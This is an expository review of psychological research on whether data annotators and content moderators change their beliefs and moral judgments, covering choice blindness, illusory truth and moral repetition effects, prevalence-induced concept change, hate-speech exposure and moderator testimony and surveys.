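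*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

People might well care more about right and wrong than about strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral statements in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard. About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The others rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email. Both groups used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

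The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered reversed versions of some statements. A person who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The experimenter asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them, and two of the three had been reversed.

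Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either on the spot or when the experimenter asked about them afterwards, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. They missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than others. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then judged transcripts of the explanations. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

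Hall and colleagues explained the trick straight afterwards, so they could not see whether anyone's view had moved. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed the explanation. They ran the same experiment twice, with 140 and then 232 people at a Swedish university. It went as follows:

1. On a tablet, participants marked how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals, such as putting the state back in charge of schools, on a scale from 0 to 100.
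2. The experimenter went over four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale.
3. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant. The other half also explained why they held that view. Anyone could press a button to correct an answer.
4. A few minutes later, participants answered many of the same questions on paper, and they did so again about a week later.

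Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. The answers they accepted moved a long way afterwards, and after a week had still moved 13 or 14 points further than the ones they corrected. But participants chose which alterations to accept, and they tended to accept them where they had felt less sure. It is fairer to compare all altered answers, accepted or not, with all unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which answers to alter.

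| | 140 participants | 232 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Extra movement towards the altered answer after a few minutes (0–100 scale) | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| Extra movement after about a week | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Altered answers on the other side of the midpoint after a week | 26% | 27% |
| Unaltered answers on the other side after a week | 12% | 17% |

A few minutes after the conversation, people may simply have repeated what they had seen on the tablet, but this is a less convincing explanation for the change that remained a week later. Chen and Risen's objection cannot explain that lasting change either. Participants' first answers revealed their real leanings, so any preference the scale had missed should have pulled them back towards those answers rather than towards the altered ones.

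It is unclear whether giving reasons for an altered answer makes people's views shift further. Among accepted alterations, the shift was about 10 points larger when participants had given reasons, which Strandberg and colleagues regard as one of their main findings. However, participants who had to give reasons also corrected more alterations (53% and 56% in the two experiments, against 44% and 46%), so the alterations they still accepted may have concerned weaker views, which could move further with or without an explanation. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift a few minutes later, a difference that could be due to chance. People who talked for longer defending an altered answer did not shift further either.

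Other studies have had mixed results. Strandberg and colleagues note that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya and colleagues, 2014) found a shift in people's preferences for faces, but that the shift had disappeared a week later. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's answers to political statements and found no change in how they intended to vote, although an earlier Swedish experiment had found one.

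### Choice blindness in a rating task

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) applied the method to the work of raters. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public collection that developers use for RLHF, and picked the better answer in each. For ten of the pairs, participants then saw one answer alone on a new page, were told that they had selected it, and were asked to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected.

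Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

That participant was not typical, though. Wu used language models to compare each justification with both answers, and checked the results by hand. Only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 69 drew on the answer the person had chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. Some people may have settled on a reason before the page changed and typed it without reading closely.

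Many of the raters may not have started with much of a preference. They agreed with the collection's existing labels on 56% of pairs, while choosing at random would give about 50%. This is consistent with Ghafouri and colleagues' doubt that raters always have a preference to record.

Wu never asked participants to judge the same answers again, so the experiment can't show whether defending an answer they hadn't chosen made anyone like it more. Wu does write that choice blindness changes preferences, but bases this on earlier work with faces and political attitudes. A swap would also be much easier to spot on many professional rating platforms, which, unlike Wu's task, keep both answers on the screen. Wu's two other experiments tested whether AI models acting as judges object when told they chose the other answer, and how wrong labels affect a reward model.

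### Did people notice and keep quiet?

All these figures count a swap as undetected if the participant didn't mention it, but a participant might have noticed, assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and carried on.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for silent detection of this kind in 64 people. Participants chose between pairs of pictures on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture in eight of 30 rounds. Meanwhile, a camera measured the width of their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pairs.

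With colour photographs, participants said nothing about 138 swaps at the time, but afterwards they correctly picked out 115 of them. They seldom picked pairs that had not been swapped, so they weren't guessing. With black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, they picked out only 20 of 68. Their pupils widened both at swaps they reported and at swaps they did not. Grassi and colleagues conclude that participants had noticed about 65% of the swaps they did not report. Of the ten people who never objected to a swapped photograph, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

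This is good evidence that choice blindness is less common than the early figures suggest, at least on a computer. It still occurs, since most of the unreported face swaps remained unidentified. Wider pupils might also reflect a vague sense that something is wrong rather than conscious awareness of the swap. Hall and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that their participants could easily have said they had misread a question, and that they seemed truly surprised when they learned of the trick. In Wu's experiment, however, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had objected to none could describe them in the final questionnaire.

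Whether people noticed the wrong answer matters less for the question of whether their preferences changed. Someone who notices it and defends it anyway has still produced arguments for it, as the students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees did. Grassi and colleagues think that some participants consciously changed their minds, especially when the two options were close. If so, those participants were less blind than they seemed, but their preferences still changed.

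### Where choosing should matter most

Rating software doesn't normally swap a rater's answers, so the closest equivalent in real work is a choice that didn't reflect a preference. When two answers are about equally good and the task doesn't allow a tie, the rater picks one more or less at random and then has a choice to stay consistent with. In experiments by Strandberg and colleagues and by Grassi and colleagues, people were less likely to object to a swapped answer when they had felt unsure about their original one. But Strandberg and colleagues couldn't establish that unsure people's views also changed more afterwards. It is therefore reasonable to expect more change after close calls than after easy ones, though this hasn't been proven. A "no preference" button would at least let raters avoid committing to a random choice.

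The risk should be greater if raters must then justify their choice in writing, because self-persuasion can add to the effect of choosing. The direct evidence for this is weaker than Strandberg and colleagues suggest, for the reasons given above, but it is consistent with the results for debaters and law students who argued for a side they had not picked. Having to justify an answer can also protect people, since participants who had to explain their answers caught somewhat more of the alterations. Much may depend on whether raters write their reasons before they choose, when the reasons can still affect the choice, or afterwards to defend it.

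Unfamiliar material should also leave people more open to change. Wu's participants, reading AI answers that were new to them, objected to far fewer swaps than Hall's participants, who answered moral questions that were in the news. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. Memory explains part of this, because a stranger's face or a paragraph about Lucifer is easy to forget. But a rater who has never thought about whether a chatbot should help someone write to an estranged parent also has no settled view to check the answer they picked against. Most adults already have a view on mocking disabled people, and labeling one more example is unlikely to change it much.

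## Does repeated exposure change what seems true or wrong?

Annotators read before they choose or justify anything. A moderator may see the same rumour or insult many times in a week, and a rater may read dozens of AI answers that make the same few points. This repetition could affect them even if they never endorse what they read.

Psychologists have found that repetition makes claims seem truer and wrongdoing seem milder, but also that borderline cases can seem worse when bad ones become rare. The direction of any change in annotators' views should therefore depend on the material they label.

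### Familiar claims seem truer

People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, such as obscure trivia. Later they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes some of the old statements with new ones.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), using a version of d that corrects for small samples. The estimate also adjusts for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. This adjustment matters because an earlier review found significant results in 96% of published studies on the effect, a suspiciously high share.

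The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that people find a statement easier to read the second time and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so the statement seems to fit better with what people already know. Both explanations allow the effect to persist when the wording changes. Reworded statements gained at least as much perceived truth as exact repeats, although only 16 results concerned rewording. A rater who reads the same claim in twenty differently phrased AI answers is therefore probably still susceptible.

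The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first meet a statement.

| At the first reading | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People only read or listened | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was | 0.42 |
| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| People received a sign that this statement was true | 0.70 |
| People received a sign that this statement was false | −0.18 |

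The negative figure means that people later found repeated statements less believable than new ones. These averages come from different sets of studies, so some of the differences between them may have other causes. But after Ye and colleagues controlled for the other features of the studies, judging truth at the start was still associated with a much smaller effect.

When researchers warned people beforehand that some statements might be false, the effect of repetition on perceived truth averaged 0.34, compared with 0.44 without a warning, and the difference was not reliable. Neither paying people to be accurate nor relevant knowledge removes the effect. Checking each claim, or learning that a particular claim is false, seems to help much more than a general warning to be careful.

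This is a problem for moderators, because most of their decisions are not about truth. Deciding whether a false rumour about immigrants counts as harassment is closer to the unrelated task in the table, which is one reason researchers have tried prompting professional moderators to think about accuracy. Raters who check an answer's facts should be better protected, although some experiments suggest that the benefit of an initial truth judgment fades after about two days.

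Most of these experiments used trivia. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17, perhaps because people read news more warily or because researchers did not choose the headlines to be ambiguous. Repetition also doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer. When it does make a statement seem truer, it changes a factual belief, such as whether disabled people mind jokes about disability, but not necessarily a moral view.

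### Familiar wrongs seem milder

Repetition also directly affects judgments of right and wrong. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) ran seven experiments in which 3,301 people rated fake-news sharing, business misconduct and everyday wrongs. They judged an act less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description of it.

Effron's explanation is that people judge an act partly by how bad it makes them feel, and that this feeling weakens each time they read about the act. One result supports this: the effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason and not emotion. That also suggests repetition had dulled their reactions without changing their principles. Annotators with a detailed guideline may therefore be less affected, since applying a written rule is presumably closer to reasoning than to reacting emotionally.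 But they may go back to relying on their feelings when they make moral judgments outside work.

In those experiments only minutes separated the readings from the judgments. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect occurs in daily life. The experiment went as follows:

1. For 15 days, 607 Americans received five text messages a day, each with a headline about corporate wrongdoing. They replied with a rating of how interesting it was.
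2. Some headlines came once in the whole period, and others came as often as every day. One false headline, for example, was about a flight attendant who slapped a crying baby.
3. On day 16, participants rated eight false headlines they had received and eight they had not, on scales from 0 to 100. They rated how unethical the behaviour was, how angry it made them, how unusual it seemed and how likely the headline was to be true.

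Participants rated the repeated wrongs 79.4 for unethicality on average, and the new ones 80.9. That difference is about half the 3 points found in Effron's experiments with similar headlines. Pillai and colleagues report it as an effect size of 0.12. Unlike d, this measure divides the average difference by how much that difference varies, so it isn't directly comparable with the other effect sizes here.

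More repetition made participants more lenient, but each extra reading had a smaller effect. In the best-fitting statistical model, the rating falls by 0.8 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of readings. A second reading lowers it by about 0.55 points and a sixteenth by about 0.05, for a total drop of 2.2 points over sixteen readings. If the same curve continued to a thousand readings, far more than anyone did in this experiment, the total drop would be only about 5.5 points. Reading about the same wrong throughout a long career would then make it seem somewhat milder, but not acceptable.

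Most of the change was associated with lower anger. A smaller part was associated with the behaviour seeming less unusual, perhaps because people confuse how often they have heard about something with how often it happens. This kind of analysis can't prove that lower anger caused the milder ratings, but that explanation fits Effron's result with the instruction to use reason.

Repetition also made the headlines more believable, raising their average truth rating from 47 to 51. Pillai and colleagues found no sign that people condemned a wrong more when they believed it had happened. They found weak evidence of the opposite, with headlines that seemed truer also seeming slightly less unethical. They speculate that people are more eager to excuse real wrongs than invented ones because it is comforting to think of the world as fair.

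The experiment resembles annotation in some ways. Days passed between readings, participants were busy with other things, and the effect lasted at least a day after the final text message. But participants read identical headlines and rated only how interesting they were, whereas an annotator reads many versions of an insult and judges each one. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to extend to different descriptions of the same wrong, but they did not test this. It is also unclear whether judging a wrong every time would dull anger as much as reading about it in passing. For factual claims, the right kind of early judgment removed most of the effect of repetition.

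### Rare wrongs and borderline cases

An annotator's standards can also shift without any item being repeated. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), had 84 Harvard students act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. Several hundred other people had rated the proposals in advance, so the researchers could sort them into three groups:

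- Ethical: participants list the cities they would most like to visit.
- Ambiguous: participants receive a plant that the researcher calls a remedy for itching, but it actually causes itching.
- Unethical: participants lick a frozen piece of human faeces.

Half the students saw equal numbers of each group of proposals throughout. For the other half, the share of unethical proposals was a third for the first 96 decisions and then fell in steps to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals that they would probably have approved at the start. Students who saw a constant mix did not change in this way. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, because a concept such as "unethical" expands when clear examples of it become rare.

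The researchers tested how robust the effect was with coloured dots. Students decided whether each of up to 1,000 dots was blue, while the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue became rare, students called more of the purplish dots blue, even when they had been told that blue dots would become less common. Neither instructions to be consistent nor a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students prevented the shift, although the bonus seems to have reduced it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue. The researchers did not try warnings or payment with the research proposals, so it is only a guess that these measures would fail there too.

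### Parducci's range-frequency rule

The most developed explanation is much older than these experiments. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people judge an item by its place among the other items they have seen. His range-frequency rule combines two kinds of place:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, from 0 (as mild as possible) to 1 (as severe as possible). R is the item's position between the mildest and most severe items, so an item halfway between them has an R of 0.5. F is the share of the other items that are milder. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the person relies on range rather than frequency.

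Suppose a joke about a disabled man is halfway up the range of severity, and a rater gives range and frequency equal weight, so w is 0.5. In a week of mostly harmless material, 80% of the other items are milder than the joke, compared with 20% in a week of mostly vicious material.

| | R | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless week | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 |
| Mostly vicious week | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 |

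A rater who calls everything above 0.5 harmful labels the joke harmful in the first week but not in the second. The rater's view of mocking disabled people may be the same in both weeks, with the label changing only because the rater is comparing the joke with different items.

The rule also predicts that a few extreme posts can undo the shift. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 in the harmless week, with the joke at 50, and a few posts with a severity of 125 arrive. They hardly affect F, but R falls to 50 divided by 125, or 0.4, and J falls to 0.6. If the worst posts reach 250, R is 0.2 and J is back to 0.5. Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) that Levari tested this idea in 2022 and found that widening the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the effect. A developer could regularly show annotators the same reference examples, from trivial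 to extreme, so that the range they compare posts against doesn't depend on the week's queue.

The mix of examples can sometimes change how things seem to people, as well as how they label them. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, people rated how similar colours looked without putting them into categories, and the mix of colours still affected their ratings. Something similar could happen with offensiveness, so that the joke really does feel worse in a week when most of the material is harmless.

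Albrecht and Spektor say researchers don't yet know whether the shift lasts or depends on what a person has just seen. They also doubt that it is universal. In experiments on body size, for example, it appeared in judgments of women but not of men, which the range-frequency rule doesn't explain. People may apply standards from outside the experiment, as annotators surely do on moral questions they have thought about before.

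### Feedback can reverse the shift

Levari's students got no feedback on whether their answers were right. Annotators sometimes get such feedback, for instance when a company mixes in test items with known answers or a supervisor audits their work, and it can change the direction in which their judgments shift.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment and analysed the answers of 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after each dot and once without. When blue dots became rare, people without feedback called more of the in-between dots blue, as in the earlier experiment, but with feedback they called fewer of them blue. The same reversal occurred in a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, except when people had done the version with feedback first.

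Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback track their own answers. They notice that they often say "not blue", suspect that they are being too strict, and start saying "blue" more. With feedback, they can track their mistakes instead. When few dots are blue, most mistakes come from calling a dot blue when it isn't, so people become more reluctant to call a dot blue.

The effect of feedback can also continue after the feedback stops. People who began with feedback stayed reluctant in the later rounds without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports the same result for users of a medical image labelling app, who judged pictures of skin lesions. Without feedback, these users showed only a weak version of Levari's effect, which could have been due to chance.

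Levari's effect may therefore be weaker in realistic work than in the original experiments. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe similar results for road hazards and cancerous blood cells. In both tasks, feedback made people less willing to report rare targets, but withholding feedback did not reliably make them more willing.

Caruso and colleagues also pooled 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had found one. The effect was very large, at 1.80, though small studies may have inflated it. Immediate feedback made the effect stronger. Summaries at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but that evidence comes from a single publication.

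Moderators do both kinds of task. Looking for two seconds of abuse in an hour of ordinary video is a search, and a moderator will probably miss more of the abuse if it is rare. Deciding whether a joke is harmful is a classification, and a moderator may apply "harmful" more broadly if harmful jokes are rare. The same person could therefore overlook serious violations and be too strict with jokes without any change in moral views.

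Unlike the colour of a dot, the "right answer" to a moral question comes from the company, so feedback teaches annotators where the company draws the line. In Lyu's experiments, people without feedback differed a good deal in what they called blue, while those with feedback gave much more similar answers. This consistency is useful to a developer, but it would hide the annotators' own standards. The feedback experiments used stimuli such as dots, shapes and medical images, so they don't show whether moral judgments reverse in the same way.

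### Hate speech and desensitisation

Hate speech is the material closest to what many moderators see. In 2018 Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski combined surveys with an experiment and found that exposure to hate speech made people less sensitive to it and more prejudiced against its targets. *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, a systematic review, describes a two-step process in which prejudiced attitudes come to seem normal and people then become more biased against the groups the speech attacks. More bias would be worse than a shifted threshold, because it affects how a person regards other people.

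Some later work reports similar effects. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* links exposure to weaker brain responses to other people's suffering. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, another systematic review, cites research in which bystanders who often encountered hateful content intervened less. The effect may be reversible, since exercises that encourage empathy have made people more sensitive to hate speech again.

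The survey evidence links exposure to prejudice but doesn't show which came first, since people who already dislike a minority may spend more time in places where others insult it. Unlike annotators, bystanders and ordinary social media users have no duty to judge what they see, and this may make a considerable difference.

In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) put 2,622 Germans and Americans in the position of a moderator. Each person read eight invented posts, which ranged from mild generalisations to death threats. They rated how offensive and hateful each post was and chose what should happen, from nothing to deletion or a prison sentence for the sender. They also answered questions about free speech, a random half before seeing the posts and the other half afterwards, so a difference between the halves shows the effect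 of judging the posts.

Judging the posts lowered support for letting people voice deeply offensive opinions in public by 8 percentage points. In Germany, it also lowered support for an anti-Muslim statement by 5 points, the opposite of what Soral and colleagues' results would suggest. Munzert and colleagues had predicted a change in this direction because the task draws attention to hate speech as a problem. The effects were small (d below 0.25), and people answered straight after judging eight posts. Moderators see far more than that, and the experiment doesn't show whether the reaction would grow, wear off or reverse.

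The same experiment also showed signs of desensitisation. People rated the second to eighth posts as less offensive and hateful than the first, but were more inclined to delete them. Perhaps the first post seemed worse because people had nothing to compare it with, as the range-frequency rule would suggest. A company that wants to know whether its moderators are changing should measure how hateful they find posts separately from how willing they are to delete them, because one can fall while the other rises.

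### Which effect should dominate?

No experiment described here compared the effects of repetition and rarity, so any prediction about a real queue must combine results from separate studies. Those studies suggest the following for a borderline item, such as the joke about a disabled man.

| Annotator's material | Effect of repetition | Effect of the surrounding items | Likely result for the joke |
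|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly severe, with many similar posts | Milder | Milder | Seems milder |
| Mostly harmless and varied, no feedback | Very little | Worse | Seems worse |
| Mostly harmless and varied, feedback on every item | Very little | Fewer "harmful" labels | "Harmful" less often |
| Mostly harmless, no feedback, but the same joke keeps returning | Milder | Worse | Probably seems worse |

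A moderator whose software forwards only the worst posts is in the first row, where both effects make a joke seem milder. A large shift is probably most likely in this setting. Many raters are closer to the second row, because most of the AI answers they compare are harmless, and the answers may become even more harmless as developers improve their models. A rater who calls more and more answers harmful may therefore be responding to better answers rather than developing stricter values.

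In the last row, the two effects conflict. Repetition moved ratings by one to three points out of 100 in the experiments on wrongdoing. In the worked example, changing the surrounding items moved the joke from 0.35 to 0.65, or 30 points on the same scale. That example assumes equal weights and an extreme change of mix, so the real difference is surely smaller, but it would have to be about a tenth as large for repetition to have the greater effect.

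For the most severe material, though, repetition is the main influence. The worst post in a queue has an R of 1 and an F of about 1, so the range-frequency rule gives it a judgment close to 1 whatever else the queue contains. The other posts therefore can't make it seem much better or worse. The wrongs in Pillai and colleagues' headlines were this severe, with ratings around 80, and repetition still made them seem slightly milder.

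The effects of rarity and repetition may also differ in how long they last. If a joke seems worse only because the other items in the queue are harmless, that impression should weaken once the annotator sees other things outside work. Repetition dulls anger at the wrong itself, not just at how it compares with other items, and the dulling can last at least a day after the last exposure. Repetition is therefore more likely than rarity to change an annotator's moral views outside the task, though rarity may change more labels.

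## Do content moderators come to accept what they review?

Some content moderators say they ended up believing claims they reviewed. They may read versions of the same claim for months, whereas people in experiments on repetition read a claim a few times over minutes or days.

The best-known testimony comes from Phoenix, Arizona, where the outsourcing company Cognizant employed about 1,000 people to review posts for Facebook. Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former workers there for *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, published by the news site The Verge. One, whom Newton calls Randy, had audited other moderators' decisions for about a year. He saw many videos claiming that 9/11 was not a terrorist attack and came to believe them. He also concluded that several gunmen carried out the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, although the FBI had found only one. Another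 former worker had begun to question parts of the history of the Holocaust.

The Phoenix moderators were at first horrified by the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. As conspiracy posts arrived, some began to say that a student they had seen on television looked too old to be in school, and they spent work time looking up the theories.

These accounts are weak evidence about moderators in general. Newton spoke to a dozen people at one site, and nobody had recorded what they believed before they took the job. In any group of 1,000 American adults, a few would probably doubt the official account of 9/11 whatever their job. A Facebook spokeswoman said the stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. Five workers who met Newton with their boss beside them described the job more favourably, and one of them said most posts were very mild.

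The missing baseline matters less for Parkland. The shooting happened after these moderators had started the job, so none of them could have arrived believing it was a hoax. But they may already have been drawn to conspiracy theories, and ordinary Facebook users could have seen the same posts.

The moderators also influenced one another. One auditor tried to persuade colleagues that the Earth is flat, and six moderators said that conspiracy theories were often well received at work. A single persuasive colleague could have converted several moderators, even if the posts alone would have convinced nobody.

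Working conditions may have contributed too. One moderator made up to 400 decisions a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. The job paid $28,800 a year, and people could lose it over a few errors a week. Confidentiality agreements discouraged moderators from discussing the work at home, where someone might have challenged a theory they had picked up. But people can probably come to believe what they review even without these conditions. Kate Starbird, who studies online disinformation at the University of Washington, said that members of her research team had also begun to believe some of the theories they were reading about, as Owen (2019) reported for Nieman Lab.

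Nearly all of these are changes in factual belief. A moderator who thinks the Parkland shooting was a hoax can still believe it is wrong to shoot children. Doubts about the Holocaust are harder to classify, because people who deny it are often hostile to Jews. Newton doesn't report what the worker who doubted it thought of Jews.

Two other moderators at the site seem to have kept their moral views. Li said that colleagues competed to send each other the most racist memes, and that he later caught himself saying offensive things in a grocery store. His habits had changed, but he evidently still thought the remarks were wrong. Facebook's rules did not protect autistic people, so Miguel left up a post saying they should be sterilised, but he still found it offensive.

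There is less testimony about moral or political views. The Washington Examiner's *‘Dystopic society’* summarises a Guardian report in which moderators in Berlin said some of their colleagues had apparently adopted far-right views. The claim is second-hand, and those colleagues might have described themselves differently.

### An experiment during the working day

Newton's report was one reason why Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested moderators experimentally. They worked with TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms. In the first experiment, 199 of its moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, did the following during a shift:

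1. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false.
2. They filled in questionnaires about themselves.
3. They rated the accuracy of 48 headlines, from 1 (definitely inaccurate) to 6 (definitely accurate). These were the 16 they had already seen and 32 new ones.

The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Repetition raised the average rating by 0.10 points, and by about as much for false headlines as for true ones. True headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones, so reading a headline once before had about a seventh as much effect on its rating as whether it was true.

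Lin and colleagues then tested an accuracy prompt as a remedy, asking some people at the first reading to rate how accurate the headlines were instead of how interesting. The test included 997 members of the public in India, 1,184 in the Philippines and another 239 TaskUs moderators. The table shows how much higher or lower people later rated false headlines they had seen before, compared with new false ones.

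| | Rated interest first | Rated accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Public in India | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Public in the Philippines | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| TaskUs moderators | +0.09 | about −0.06 |

In each group, judging accuracy first removed the effect. The moderators who rated interest were about as susceptible to it as the public, so their training apparently made them neither more nor less vulnerable.

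The result for moderators is less certain than it appears in the table. The prompt lowered the effect of repetition by 0.15 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.28. When Lin and colleagues also included true headlines, repetition had only a weak effect on the moderators who rated interest (0.06, interval −0.01 to 0.12). Of the 289 moderators recruited, 50 did not finish, and the survey software did not record which version those 50 had received.

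The moderators also read the headlines in a questionnaire that didn't ask them to do their normal task of judging whether content breaks a platform's rules. Lin and colleagues had thought that the habit of checking content might protect moderators, but it didn't when they rated headlines for interest. It might still protect them at work, at least under rules that require them to check whether a post is true.

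The experiment took place in one session, so it can't show whether the change lasts or grows over months. It also used headlines on a single subject and measured only factual belief. Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs and one for Google. Both companies would benefit from a cheap remedy, although the researchers did register their main analyses in advance.

Lin and colleagues suggest that companies occasionally ask moderators to judge whether a post is accurate, even when that isn't the main task. Companies may think they already do this, because many audit moderators for "accuracy". But in Phoenix, the word meant agreement with the auditors. Miguel complained that if he and an auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct. A target of 95% on that measure gives moderators no particular reason to ask whether a claim is true.

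### What recent studies measure

Researchers have studied moderators' mental health far more than their opinions. Even on mental health, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) found little consensus on what to measure. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* covers 143 papers on psychological measures from related occupations and describes 12 measures that researchers could adapt for moderators.

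Surveys find a great deal of distress among moderators. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and found that 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress. Former moderators were more distressed than current ones, which could mean that the harm lasts or that the most distressed people leave.

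*I've Seen Enough* also covers 166 moderators who worked for international contractors. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and nearly half scored above the cut-off for depression. A score above the cut-off is not a diagnosis. Among the 19 US moderators in the same paper, five scored above the PTSD cut-off, but clinical interviewers found the disorder in only one.

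These surveys measured symptoms and working conditions, not prejudice or views of right and wrong. *I've Seen Enough* came closest to measuring attitudes with a questionnaire on negative thoughts, such as feeling up against the world. People who frequently had these thoughts were more likely to have symptoms of depression and PTSD, but the thoughts are themselves typical of depression.

The researchers also measured empathy, but as a trait that might predict illness, not as something the job might change. The US moderators and 26 other technology workers filled in the questionnaires twice, three months apart, so comparing their answers could show whether the moderators' empathy had changed more than the other workers'. With groups this small, only a large difference would be detectable.

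In a longer study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, TaskUs followed 311 moderators in its resilience programme for 18 months. According to TaskUs, the study measured traumatic stress, perceived stress, resilience, burnout and the satisfaction moderators got from helping others. A few questions about moral views in each of the three surveys would have supplied much of the missing evidence.

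Research projects that recruit their own annotators have the same gap. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), Saha, Garimella and colleagues had seven students label whether 4,782 messages from Indian political WhatsApp groups spread fear of Muslims. Three students read each message, so each student read roughly 2,000 on average. Many of the messages made long, seemingly reasoned arguments, which were arguably more likely to persuade a reader than plain insults. Saha and colleagues advised the students to take breaks and met them regularly to check on their mental health. They noted that no study had tested how labelling fear speech affects annotators, but they don't report asking the students about their own views of Muslims.

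### Numb at work, wary outside it

The most detailed account of how moderators see the world comes from interviews. For *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) spoke to 11 people from eight countries who reviewed child sexual abuse material. Many had learned to shut down their feelings during the first few months, and some had become numb to what they saw.

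But the same moderators also described becoming more sensitive. They worried more about children's safety, and one warned an aunt that even a simple online game could be dangerous. A couple of the women had become suspicious of men in general. Some material never became easier to watch. For one moderator who had a dog, this included videos of people abusing animals.

Spence and colleagues suggest that people who moderate hate speech might come to agree with it, but they did not test this. The one hate speech moderator they quote, from an earlier study by another researcher, showed no sign of agreeing with it. Instead, the posts had changed what this moderator feared. The moderator had begun to check white men's tattoos for hate symbols when out in public, and hated doing it.

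*HateBuffer* (2025), a project that softens hateful text before moderators read it, also warns of both numbness and heightened reactions, but it did not measure either. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a way of coping in which moderators keep an emotional distance at work and deliberately strengthen their protective reactions in daily life. Numbness during a shift is therefore poor evidence that a moderator's moral views have changed, since someone who copes this way could watch a cruel video calmly at work and still be outraged by cruelty that evening.

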